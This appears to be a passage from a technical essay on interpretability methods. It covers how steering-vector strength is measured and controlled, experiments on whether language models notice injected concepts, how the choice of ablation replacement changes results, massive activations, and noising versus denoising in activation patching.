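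A much smaller intervention was enough to flip the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues take this as another sign that the feature accounts for less of the variance, but they do not claim that the network relies on it more.

Fixed-length pushes would rank the hard feature above the easy one, but deleting the low-variance directions would suggest the opposite ranking, although the network uses both features in the same way. With all but the two directions of greatest variance deleted, one of these networks still got every easy answer right but could only guess at the hard ones. It needed at least four directions to do better on those.

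A hypothetical layer shows where the difference comes from. It has two independent yes-or-no features and a total variance of 20. One feature explains 50% of the variance and the other 5%. Each is present half the time, so a feature whose difference vector has length $d$ contributes a variance of $d^2/4$. The network computes both equally well, with a logit difference of +4 when the feature is present and −4 when it is absent.

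| | Strong feature | Weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 10 | 1 |
| Length of the difference vector | 6.32 | 2 |
| Change in logit difference per unit of length | 1.26 | 4 |
| Push needed to reach a logit difference of 0 | 3.16 | 1 |
| The same push as a multiple of the difference vector | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding a push of length 2 along the weak feature's direction, starting from an input with neither feature, moves the logit difference from −4 to +4. The same push along the strong feature's direction moves it only to −1.47, so the answer stays the same. The weak feature looks about 3.2 times as easy to change only because the strong feature's amplitude is $\sqrt{0.50/0.05}$ times as large. For both features, the answer flips when the push is half the length of that feature's own difference vector.

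Real inputs scatter around the average for their class, so their answers don't all flip at the halfway point. Lampinen and colleagues mark the full length of the difference vector as the push they would expect to flip every answer.

The effect of a fixed-length push does measure how easily noise can disturb a feature. If random noise with a standard deviation of 1 were added to every direction of the invented layer, the network would get the weak feature wrong about 16% of the time and the strong one less than 0.1% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues also suggest that their result may bear on how robust each feature is.

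### Choosing a unit

When the output depends linearly on the layer, steering by one full difference vector has a simple meaning. With $w$ for the readout weights and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the mean activity with and without the feature,

$$w \cdot v = w\cdot\mu_1 - w\cdot\mu_0 = \overline{\mathrm{LD}}_1 - \overline{\mathrm{LD}}_0.$$

If the remaining layers are linear, adding the difference between the mean activations for two kinds of input changes the output by the difference between the network's average outputs for those inputs. With nonlinear layers, the steering effect can differ from this natural difference, so comparing them becomes useful. If steering changes the output far more than the feature normally does, the intervention may be acting through a hidden pathway.

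Measurements in this unit also don't depend on the scale of a layer's activity. If we multiply the activity by ten and divide the weights that read it by ten, a push of length 2 has a tenth of its former effect, but a push of half a difference vector has the same effect as before. It therefore makes little sense to compare pushes of equal length across models or layers. Activity in a language model usually grows from layer to layer, so a push of length 5 may be enormous near the start and negligible near the end.

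Some researchers scale the push to the length of the activity instead. This accounts for growth, but the length also includes the constant offset that all inputs share. If the invented layer had an offset of length 30, its activity would be about 30.3 long. A push 10% as long would fall just short of flipping the strong feature but would move the weak one three times as far as needed.

Adding the same multiple of each concept's difference vector pushes the model further for some concepts than for others, because the vectors differ in length. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) steers a 27-billion-parameter model towards 500 different concepts, usually by adding four times the concept's vector. These vectors have a mean length of 4,664 and a standard deviation of 982, so a concept one standard deviation above the mean gets a push about 53% longer than a concept one standard deviation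 below it. If the model reacts more to the first concept, the cause may be the concept or the longer push. A multiplier of four also moves the activity four times the distance between the concept and the average of the comparison words.

It is sensible to report the length of the push on its own, relative to the difference vector, and relative to the activity. Claiming that one feature has more influence than another requires at least the length relative to the difference vector.

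### Vectors that work on some inputs and backfire on others

Even with the unit settled, the effect may come from something other than the intended concept. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, and 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, one of which shows a particular trait or opinion. They added between −1.5 and 1.5 times the difference vector between the two answers, recorded the logit of the trait answer minus the logit of the other, and fitted a straight line to this difference against the multiplier. They call the line's slope steerability.

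The averages hid large differences between inputs. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. The effect depended partly on whether the trait answer happened to be "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No". In some datasets, these two incidental details explained a large part of the variation.

Suppose the slope is 3 when "Yes" is the trait answer and −1 when "No" is. If the effects of the trait and of a bias towards "Yes" add up, the vector has a slope of 1 towards the trait and 2 towards "Yes". A researcher who used only questions with "Yes" as the trait answer would report an effect of 3, two-thirds of which came from the bias towards "Yes".

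Tan and colleagues distinguish this from a model's ordinary preference for one answer. A preference for "Yes" raises the whole line without changing its slope, so subtracting the unsteered score removes it. Here the slope depends on the answer. The problem remained even though they had balanced the training data so that each letter and each word was the trait answer equally often. They say they do not fully understand these failures.

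The effects in Llama and Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets, even though the models differ in size, architecture and training data. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. A large slope may therefore reflect how someone wrote the questions as much as how a particular network works.

They also changed the instructions in the prompt. Steering usually still worked, though on average less well. It transferred better between prompts to which the unsteered model already responded in similar ways, but the correlation between the difference in behaviour and the transfer was weak in Llama (−0.26) and moderate in Qwen (−0.46). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* summarises the finding more strongly, as showing that vectors generalise best when the model already displays the behaviour without steering. If so,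 steering is least dependable for behaviours the model doesn't already display, which are the ones people most want to produce by steering.

Later work looked for causes in the geometry of the activity. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, but their effects varied widely between inputs and were often the opposite of those intended. No type was clearly the best, even though the vectors often pointed in different directions. Steering was more effective when the individual differences in activity between positive and negative training examples pointed the same way, and when the two groups were better separated.

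Agreement between the individual differences also affects the unit. If a vector is the average of $n$ differences, each of length 1 and with an average cosine similarity of $c$ between pairs, its squared length is

$$\lVert v\rVert^2 = \frac1n + \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)c.$$

For large $n$ and $c = 0.25$, the average is half as long as the differences it came from. A researcher who sees little effect at a multiplier of 1 may double the multiplier. This restores the length but doesn't change the direction, so on many inputs the vector still points well away from the change that would have produced the intended effect.

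### Controls, and what each can rule out

Suppose adding a vector for "music" makes a model more likely to answer "yes" when we ask whether a short story takes place at a concert. Several controls can test whether the concept of music caused the change.

The most common control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If it works just as well, any vector of that length would probably have had the same effect. This control is rather lenient. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with any given direction. If the network responds mainly to a small number of directions, a random vector will be largely unaligned with them, whereas a vector built from real activity is more likely to align with some.

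A vector for an unrelated concept, such as rivers, is a stricter test. Researchers build it the same way and can give it the same length, so it should share whatever such vectors have in common. If the river vector also makes the model say "yes" about the concert, the music concept did not cause that answer.

Another option is to shuffle the labels, so that a random half of the examples counts as "music", and compute the vector again. This tests whether the procedure produces effective vectors even from meaningless groups. The two random groups have similar averages, so the shuffled vector is short and has to be lengthened to match the real one. It also points mostly along directions in which the activity varies a lot. In the invented layer, its squared length along the strong feature would on average be ten times that along the weak one. A lengthened shuffled vector could therefore easily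 flip the strong feature by accident.

Centring removes what all the examples share, including the constant offset that dominated the story vectors of Jorgensen and colleagues. Subtracting the average over many other topics also removes anything common to all prompts with the same wording, but some unwanted differences can remain. For example, if "music" is a more common word than most of the other topic words, the centred vector may still reflect word frequency.

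It also helps to measure the effect at many strengths, including negative ones. Let $E(\alpha)$ be the change in the output when we add $\alpha$ times the vector. It always splits into two parts:

$$E(\alpha) = \tfrac12\big[E(\alpha)-E(-\alpha)\big] + \tfrac12\big[E(\alpha)+E(-\alpha)\big]$$

The first part reverses when the push does, as expected if the vector moves the activity from "no music" towards "music". The second part is the same in both directions, which is more typical of general disruption. The slope that Tan and colleagues fitted depends only on the first part, because their strengths were symmetrical around zero. An experiment with only positive strengths mixes the two parts. The curve also shows whether the effect begins within the natural range or only when the push is several times as long as the difference vector.

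None of these controls is enough if the vector makes the model say "yes" to everything. To check for that, researchers keep the vector and change the question, for instance to "Is the Earth flat?"

The forum post *Introspection or confusion?* explains how steering can make "yes" more common even if the vector does not specifically promote it. When a model gives "no" a much higher probability than "yes", the logit difference between "yes" and "no" is strongly negative, and almost any disturbance will bring it closer to zero. A change from −4 to −1, for example, raises the probability of "yes" from about 2% to 27%. The post therefore recommends reporting logit differences on the control questions as well as counts of answers, since the logit difference can shift a lot without changing any answer.

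### Whether models notice injected concepts

A recent line of research needs nearly all of these controls. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activity, and asked whether they detected one. For each of 50 words, he recorded a model's activity after "Tell me about" and the word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector. In some trials, he added one of these vectors to the model's activity from just before the question until the end of the answer.

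The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept. In 100 trials without a vector, the production models never reported an injection, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey claims only a functional ability to report internal states and does not address subjective experience.

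Injections worked best at two and four times the strength of the concept vector. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and very strong ones produced garbled text or answers full of the concept. With a vector for "dust", one answer mentioned a faint speck of dust.

In Lindsey's controls on Opus 4.1, concept vectors did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. This is good evidence that length alone doesn't explain the result. But the negatives of the concept vectors, at strength 4, worked about as well as the originals, and the words the model then claimed to notice showed no pattern. Much of the effect is therefore the same in both directions. This is consistent with the model detecting that something is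 unusual, and it gives little reason to think that detection depends on the concept.

#### A shift towards "yes"

Lindsey's result on unrelated questions does not carry over to smaller models. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) measured the logit difference between "YES" and "NO" in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The difference was −3.96 without an injection. The largest injections at the first layer raised it by 3.19, and if we count every rise as a detection, the model was right 97.3% of the time.

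The same injections raised the logit difference by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on these questions and on the detection question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. The apparent detection was entirely a general shift towards "yes". Even the 97.3% figure needs careful interpretation, because the average logit difference rose by 3.19, from −3.96 to −0.77, so the model still favoured "NO" on average.

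*Introspection or entropy?*, another forum post, reports the same problem in open models. It also explains how a model can name the right concept without having detected anything. Once the answer begins with a claim to have noticed a thought, it has to continue with what the thought was about. The vector is still active and makes words related to the concept more likely, which the post calls "concept leakage".

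In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoided this by switching the vector off before asking the question. They injected a concept while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed an earlier part of the conversation, so only the stored traces of that activity could affect the answer. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might gain access to its earlier states, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from about 0.8% to 39.9%. Random noise of the same length had almost no effect.

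The control questions included some with a firm "no", some with a firm "yes", and some with no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. A rough calculation shows why using more than one kind helps. If "yes" and "no" are the only answers, a rise in the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% means that the logit difference rose from −4.82 to −0.41. The injection might have added 4.41 to every question's logit difference or shrunk each one to 8.5% of its size. The table assumes that "yes" has a probability of 0.001% on a question with a firm "no".

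| Question | Before | If it adds 4.41 | If it shrinks to 8.5% | Change observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm "no" | 0.001% | 0.08% | 27% | Under 0.2 points |
| No right answer | 50% | 99% | 50% | At most 8 points |

The firm and open questions together count against both a uniform shift towards "yes", which the firm questions alone would not have revealed, and general confusion, which the open questions alone would not have revealed. But the injection also raised "yes" by up to 25.8 points on a fourth kind of question, those that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, it affected answers to these questions more than answers to the question about injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that a more diffuse disturbance could still be involved.

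They also asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list of nine, in shuffled order. In the best condition, its internal predictions carried 1.66 bits of information about the right concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model clearly identified programming, death and truth, but never cats or bread. Because the answer was a number, a mere tendency to say the concept's name can't explain this. But the injected concept may have persisted in the stored activity and affected the choice without the model detecting that it had been injected. The information about concepts was highest in a condition where detection was no better than chance.

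#### Questions that resemble the real one

A question about the shape of the Earth is very different from one about injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried controls more like the latter. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injected thought in trials without an injection, and answers to simple factual questions showed little sign of a general shift towards "yes".

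However, at many layers the models were just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection. Even at a layer and strength where this did not happen, Qwen answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked if it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked if someone was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often about its own injections than to any of these questions, so an effect remains, but it is considerably smaller than a comparison with factual questions would suggest.

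When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the content, their errors would tend to resemble the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then guess what it was. As further evidence, naming became much less accurate when the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, as expected if concept leakage had helped the models name the concept.

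Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), who found that models that report injections cannot reliably tell them apart from matched changes to the prompt text.

#### Asking where the injection was

A general tendency to say "yes" doesn't help a model identify *which* of ten sentences contains the injection. The small Llama model that had failed the yes-or-no test identified the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. After an early injection, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention most to the affected sentence, so a fairly simple mechanism may be enough.

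Both abilities were limited to early layers. Hahami and colleagues attribute this to the number of layers left to process the signal, and to later layers tending to weaken it. But they used the same range of vector lengths at every layer, so some of the decline could come from activity growing across layers, which makes a vector of the same length relatively smaller. Lindsey, who used each layer's own concept vectors, found the best results about two-thirds of the way through a different model.

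Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, scaled the push to the length of the activity and injected it at one of ten words. The model had to give the label of that word or answer "none". They used several sets of labels and shuffled them to check that the model had not just linked each position with a particular answer. This is different from shuffling the labels used to build a vector. Average accuracy was 54% for a small Qwen model, 44% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 66% for a Gemma model. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama named a position in 87% of the trials without an injection, where the correct answer was "none".

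Random directions of equal length gave less than 10% accuracy, so the concept vectors have some property that random ones lack. The comparison is weaker because Zou and colleagues had chosen the layer and strength that worked best for concept vectors, and kept only the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately. Also, "none" counts as a wrong answer, so a score below chance may only mean that the model usually reported no injection. Testing vectors for the excluded concepts would be useful too.

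In the experiments, different attention heads affected whether the model reported a position and which position it reported. Copying the outputs of 32 heads in the middle layers from a run with an injection into a run without one made the model report a position more often. One or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported. When the outputs copied into the two groups came from runs with injections at different words, the model usually reported the position from the later heads' run. A model may therefore have information about an injection that its "yes" rate does not reflect.

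#### Comparing the sizes

The strengths of these effects are hard to compare because the studies used different units and applied the vectors to different parts of the text.

| Study | Size of the push | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | 2 or 4 times the concept vector in the best runs | From just before the question to the end of the answer |
| Lederman and Mahowald | 3.5 to 6 times the vector in Qwen, 7 to 10 times in Llama | The same, in most experiments |
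| Hahami and colleagues | A length of 1 to 20 at any layer | One sentence, or two when comparing strengths |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Strength 20 in layers 21 to 42 | An earlier part of the conversation |
| Zou and colleagues | A multiple of the activity's own length | One word |

The same injection can have very different effects. In the experiments of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the probability of "yes" after an injection was 0.3% without the explanatory document and 39.9% with it, but in a larger Llama model the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. They also report that in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing directions linked to refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. A detection rate therefore depends on how readily the model reports an injection, as well as on what the injection did to the model's activity.

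## What patching and ablation measure depends on the replacement

Steering adds something to a network's activity, whereas ablation and patching replace one value with another. They measure the difference between the network's output with its original value and its output with the replacement. The same component can therefore look essential with one replacement and useless with another.

### A large constant and a small signal

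Suppose a component outputs 11 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9 when it is singular, and later layers turn this output $m$ into a logit difference of $4(m-10)$ between *are* and *is*. The output is then a constant of 10 plus a signal of +1 for plural subjects or −1 for singular ones, which give logit differences of +4 and −4. Suppose three-quarters of the test sentences have plural subjects, so the mean output is 10.5.

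Li and Janson measure a component's importance by how much worse the model matches its own original predictions after an ablation. Here is the average KL divergence from those predictions for each kind of reference value:

| Replacement | Value | Logit difference | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −40 | 29.6 |
| Value from a random sentence | 11 or 9 | +4 or −4 | 1.45 |
| Mean | 10.5 | +2 | 0.55 |
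| Optimised constant | 10.26 | +1.05 | 0.48 |

None of the replacements depends on the sentence, so each removes all the information about the subject. The rows differ because each replacement inserts something different. Zeroing also removes the constant, which the later layers were built to receive. If the component always output 10, and so carried no signal, zeroing it would still move the logit difference from 0 to −40, while setting it to its mean would change nothing. Resampling keeps the constant but inserts a definite answer, which is wrong for three-eighths of the sentences.

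Li and Janson prove that no replacement independent of the input can do less damage than the best constant. The damage from a random replacement is an average over the values it might take, so at least one of those values, used as a constant, does no more damage than the random replacement. They find the best constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. They attribute any damage beyond this minimum to spoofing, the insertion of misleading information.

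They tested this on GPT-2 small with the same two-name sentences as Makelov and colleagues. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, about two-thirds of a typical component's apparent importance under mean ablation came from the value that replaced it.

The choice of replacement also changes which components look important. Li and Janson ranked the components by their importance under each method and compared the rankings with one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a similar prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

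Optimal ablation also has a weakness, because the best constant depends on the test sentences. If 99% of them had plural subjects, the best constant would amount to a confident "plural", and the divergence in the example would fall from 0.48 to 0.04. With equal numbers of plural and singular subjects, it would be 0.60, even though the component does the same job in all three cases. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate spoofing, and on lopsided data the information inserted by the constant can be the right answer.

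Researchers who cut a model down to the parts needed for one task also have to choose a replacement for the rest. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that the model needed more components to keep performing well with zero ablation than with mean ablation. The paper suggests this is because every component writes to the same residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can disturb later ones that matter.

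### Massive activations

Real language models contain constants far larger than the 10 in the example. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few numbers in a layer's activity can be thousands of times larger than the rest. When LLaMA2-7B reads a short sentence, at most four of the about 40,000 numbers in a middle layer are massive. The largest is around 2,000, while the median size is 0.2. The massive numbers always appear in the same two dimensions, at the first word and at the first full stop or line break.

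Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations at the layer where they first appear, once with zero and once with their average over 100 texts. They measured accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks, and perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would match the model's uncertainty.

| Model | Replacement | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy |
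|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| | Zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| | Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| | Zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| | Mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing an equal number of ordinary activations had no effect. The model works just as well when the massive activations are set to their mean, the same for every text, so they hold almost no information about the text. Zeroing them does harm because it removes a constant the model needs, but a researcher who ran only the zeroing experiment might conclude that they hold crucial information about the text. In later layers, most attention goes to the words with massive activations, and what the attention heads take from those words is nearly identical for every word, so it acts as a fixed offset.

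Like the two dominant dimensions in GPT-2's final layer, these activations have a lot of variance that hardly affects the model's predictions. Across the 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B had a standard deviation of 141, compared with 0.3 for an activation of median size, so its variance was over 200,000 times as large. Replacing the massive activations with their means, which removes this variation, raised perplexity by at most 0.02 on any of the three text collections.

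Later work found that zeroing is not always so destructive. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models, this time starting each text with the special marker that the models usually see there. Zeroing the activations raised perplexity on WikiText from 4.99 to 26 million in Mistral-7B and from 10.89 to 109.65 in Falcon-7B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B and from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. The effect can differ even between two sizes of the same model. Perplexity rose from 8.05 to 101.73 in Gemma-2-2B, but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B. Setting the activations to their means left perplexity unchanged in all six models.

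Owen and colleagues looked for a property that predicts which models depend on these constants but found only a weak pattern with exceptions. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to zero-ablation results.

The mean depends on which positions and prompts are averaged. Owen and colleagues used separate averages for the first word and for later words, because massive activations differ greatly in size between the two. The location of these activations can also depend on the format of the prompt. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has them at the first full stop, or at the start marker if the text begins with one. Replacing an activation with an average over the wrong positions, or over prompts in another format, would insert a constant that doesn't normally occur at that position.

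### Keeping only the strongest directions

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. Researchers often keep the first few and discard the rest to get a simpler picture of a network. Discarding a direction usually means fixing it at its mean, so this is mean ablation of everything except the strongest directions:

$$\hat h = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big[u_j\cdot(h-\mu)\big]\,u_j$$

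Here $\mu$ is the mean activity and $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are the directions kept, in order of variance. In the invented layer with two nouns, keeping only the first direction preserves the subject's number and deletes the other noun's number. Deleting only that direction does the reverse, although the two features have the same computational role.

The same reversal occurs in the MLP of Lampinen and colleagues. When they kept only the strongest directions, the network needed fewer of them to keep answering correctly about the easy feature than about the hard one. When they instead deleted the strongest directions and kept the rest, its answers about the easy feature failed first.

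The hard feature also becomes harder to find as the network learns more easy ones. In networks with one easy feature, it appeared along the third direction. With two, three and four easy features, it moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth. The hard feature was easier to see with t-SNE, a plotting method that emphasises neighbouring points, but even then it was difficult to spot in networks with four easy features. Lampinen and colleagues expect that in a network with hundreds of features, the easy ones would obscure some important complex ones in any typical plot.

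A simplified network can also match the original on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict which type of bracket closes next in strings of nested brackets of 20 types. The models were almost perfect on arrangements they had never seen, and were right about 75% of the time when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training.

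Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention. An attention head determines which earlier symbol to read from by comparing a query vector for the current symbol with a key vector for each earlier one. They kept only the strongest directions of these vectors, as measured on training data. Keeping four directions left nearly 100% of predictions unchanged on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original model still predicted correctly, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. Replacing each vector with the average of a cluster of similar ones caused the same kind of failure.

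Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the harder cases depend on complex features that account for little variance, which the simplification deletes. The choice of data probably matters too. A direction that hardly varies on the training data looks unnecessary, but the model may rely on it for other inputs.

Weak features can't explain every failure, however. Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that has nothing to do with variance, making the head read only from the symbol with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Someone who studied the simplified model would have overestimated how well the original generalises.

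Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models to predict the next character in Java functions, then tested them on more deeply nested code and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models were again less faithful on unfamiliar code, especially for predictions that required using one particular feature precisely. The gap was smaller where many local clues helped predict the next character.

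### Erasing a concept

In concept erasure, researchers delete the directions that carry a particular concept, rather than keeping the strongest directions. They aim to leave no linear probe able to recover the concept from the layer, and then see how the model's behaviour changes. Hao and Linzen's intervention on subject number works this way when $\alpha = 1$.

Amnesic probing is a well-known version for language models. The researcher fits a probe, deletes the direction it uses, fits a new probe to what remains, and continues until no probe does better than guessing. This can remove many directions, and deleting 100 of 768 would probably damage a model whatever they contained, so the usual control is to delete the same number of random directions. If that does just as much harm, the harm from erasing the concept is little evidence that the model uses the concept.

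This control removes the same number of directions, but not the same amount of activity. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 0.13% of the variance. If a yes-or-no feature explains 5% of the variance, its direction holds at least 38 times as much. Erasing that direction could do more harm than erasing a random one simply because it changes the activity more. For a very weak feature, the control might change the activity more. Researchers can account for this with a second control that deletes random directions until the same amount of variance is gone.

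LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is a more precise method that reduces this problem. For a yes-or-no feature, it makes the mean activity the same with and without the feature, using the smallest possible average squared change. Once the means are equal, no linear probe can predict the feature better than a constant guess. LEACE deletes only one direction for such a feature and preserves the layer's overall mean. Plain projection sets the deleted coordinate to zero, so it also removes any constant offset along that direction, just as zero ablation does. Newer versions of amnesic probing use LEACE or delete only the direction of the difference vector.

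Linear erasure can still miss information that later layers use. Suppose two units copy the inputs X and Y, each on half the time, and a later layer computes their XOR. The units' mean activity is (0.5, 0.5) whether XOR is 0 or 1, so no linear probe can read XOR from them. LEACE therefore removes nothing, and the later layer computes XOR as before. The lack of effect shows only that the two units had no linear representation of XOR.

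### Choosing the corrupted prompt

In activation patching, the replacement activations come from a run on another prompt. Researchers call the prompt on which the model shows the behaviour *clean* and the altered version *corrupted*. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which copies corrupted activations into the clean run to find what breaks the behaviour, from denoising, which copies clean activations into the corrupted run to find what is enough to restore it.

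How the prompt is corrupted also affects the result. To study how a model completes a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, researchers can add random noise to the vectors of the subject's words or replace the subject with another of the same kind. Earlier work used noise and found that the effect of patching MLPs was concentrated in the early-middle layers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated the experiment with both methods and found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but no noticeable peak with a replaced subject.

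They do not claim that the peak is an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks replacing words gave more concentrated effects than adding noise. But they recommend replacing words, since noise may produce activations outside the model's normal distribution. The disagreement matters because researchers have used such peaks as evidence of where a model stores facts, and this peak depended on the method used to corrupt the prompt.

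Replacing words to make the corrupted prompt requires deciding how much the two prompts should differ. Patching misses part of the mechanism if they are too similar, but a very different prompt changes many things at once.

### When a component's effect depends on the others

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out what noising and denoising measure when many things change at once. Let $Y(r, m)$ be the output when a component has the activity $m$ and the rest of the network starts from the state $r$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. The effect of denoising is the pure indirect effect (PIE), the effect of noising is the natural indirect effect (NIE), and their difference is the interaction (INT):

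$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{PIE} &= Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)\\
\mathrm{NIE} &= Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)\\
\mathrm{INT} &= \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) - Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)
\end{aligned}$$

INT is zero when the component has the same effect in both runs. AND and OR circuits are two simple cases where it is nonzero. An AND circuit outputs 1 only if both the component and the rest are clean. An OR circuit, which is Mueller's case of overdetermination, outputs 1 if either is clean.

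| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, $Y(1,1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run with the component corrupted, $Y(1,0)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run with the component clean, $Y(0,1)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run, $Y(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| NIE (noising) | 1 | 0 |
| PIE (denoising) | 0 | 1 |
| INT | 1 | −1 |

A researcher who used only noising would conclude that the component is essential in the AND circuit and irrelevant in the OR circuit. With only denoising, they would conclude the opposite. Each conclusion correctly describes what happens in that run, but it depends on the intervention as well as the component.

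#### Distance between the runs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is limited by how far apart the two runs are. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the runs, $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $\Psi$ the computation that turns their sum into the final output. Then

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max\lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert,$$

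where the last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ in the region between the two runs. Suppose the output is simply the product of two numbers, one from the component and one from the rest. The interaction is then exactly $\delta_M\delta_B$, so halving both changes cuts it to a quarter.

The inequality gives only an upper limit on INT, although they summarise the result as showing that INT scales with distance. If $\Psi$ is linear between the runs, the interaction is zero however far apart the runs are. A large distance is therefore a reason to check for interactions, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

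#### Scores for 144 attention heads

The experiments used GPT-2 small and the same kind of two-name sentences as Li and Janson. Earlier researchers had identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as the circuit for this task and assigned roles to most of them, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues could compare the scores with known functions. They used 1,000 pairs of original and corrupted prompts. Each corrupted prompt had three different names in place of the original ones, so no name appeared twice. They measured effects as changes in the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one.

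| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the correct name | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Copies the correct name | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Keeps the copying heads off the repeated name | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Pushes towards the wrong name | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

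Some of these heads rank very differently in the two directions. Head 6 in layer 8 ranks first of all 144 heads when researchers corrupt heads in the clean run (noising), but 133rd when they restore heads in the corrupted run (denoising). Head 6 in layer 9 ranks second under denoising but 142nd under noising. Its noising score is negative, so a researcher who tested only that direction would conclude that a head known for copying the correct name makes the model worse.

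The pattern mostly fits the heads' roles. The heads that detect repetition behave like parts of an AND circuit. Restoring one of them in a prompt without a repeated name has no effect, because the rest of the mechanism lacks the input it needs. The copying heads are closer to the OR case, since restoring one produces much of the effect but the model still works without it. These are averages, however, and for 22 of the 26 heads, the denoising effect varied between prompts by more than its average size.

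#### Why a smaller interaction is not always better

Choosing more similar prompts can bring the two rankings closer to agreement, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the prompts by swapping words for similar ones instead of using three new names, the interactions nearly vanished and the two rankings almost agreed. But noising then left all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5 in layer 5, which had ranked second with the more distant prompts.

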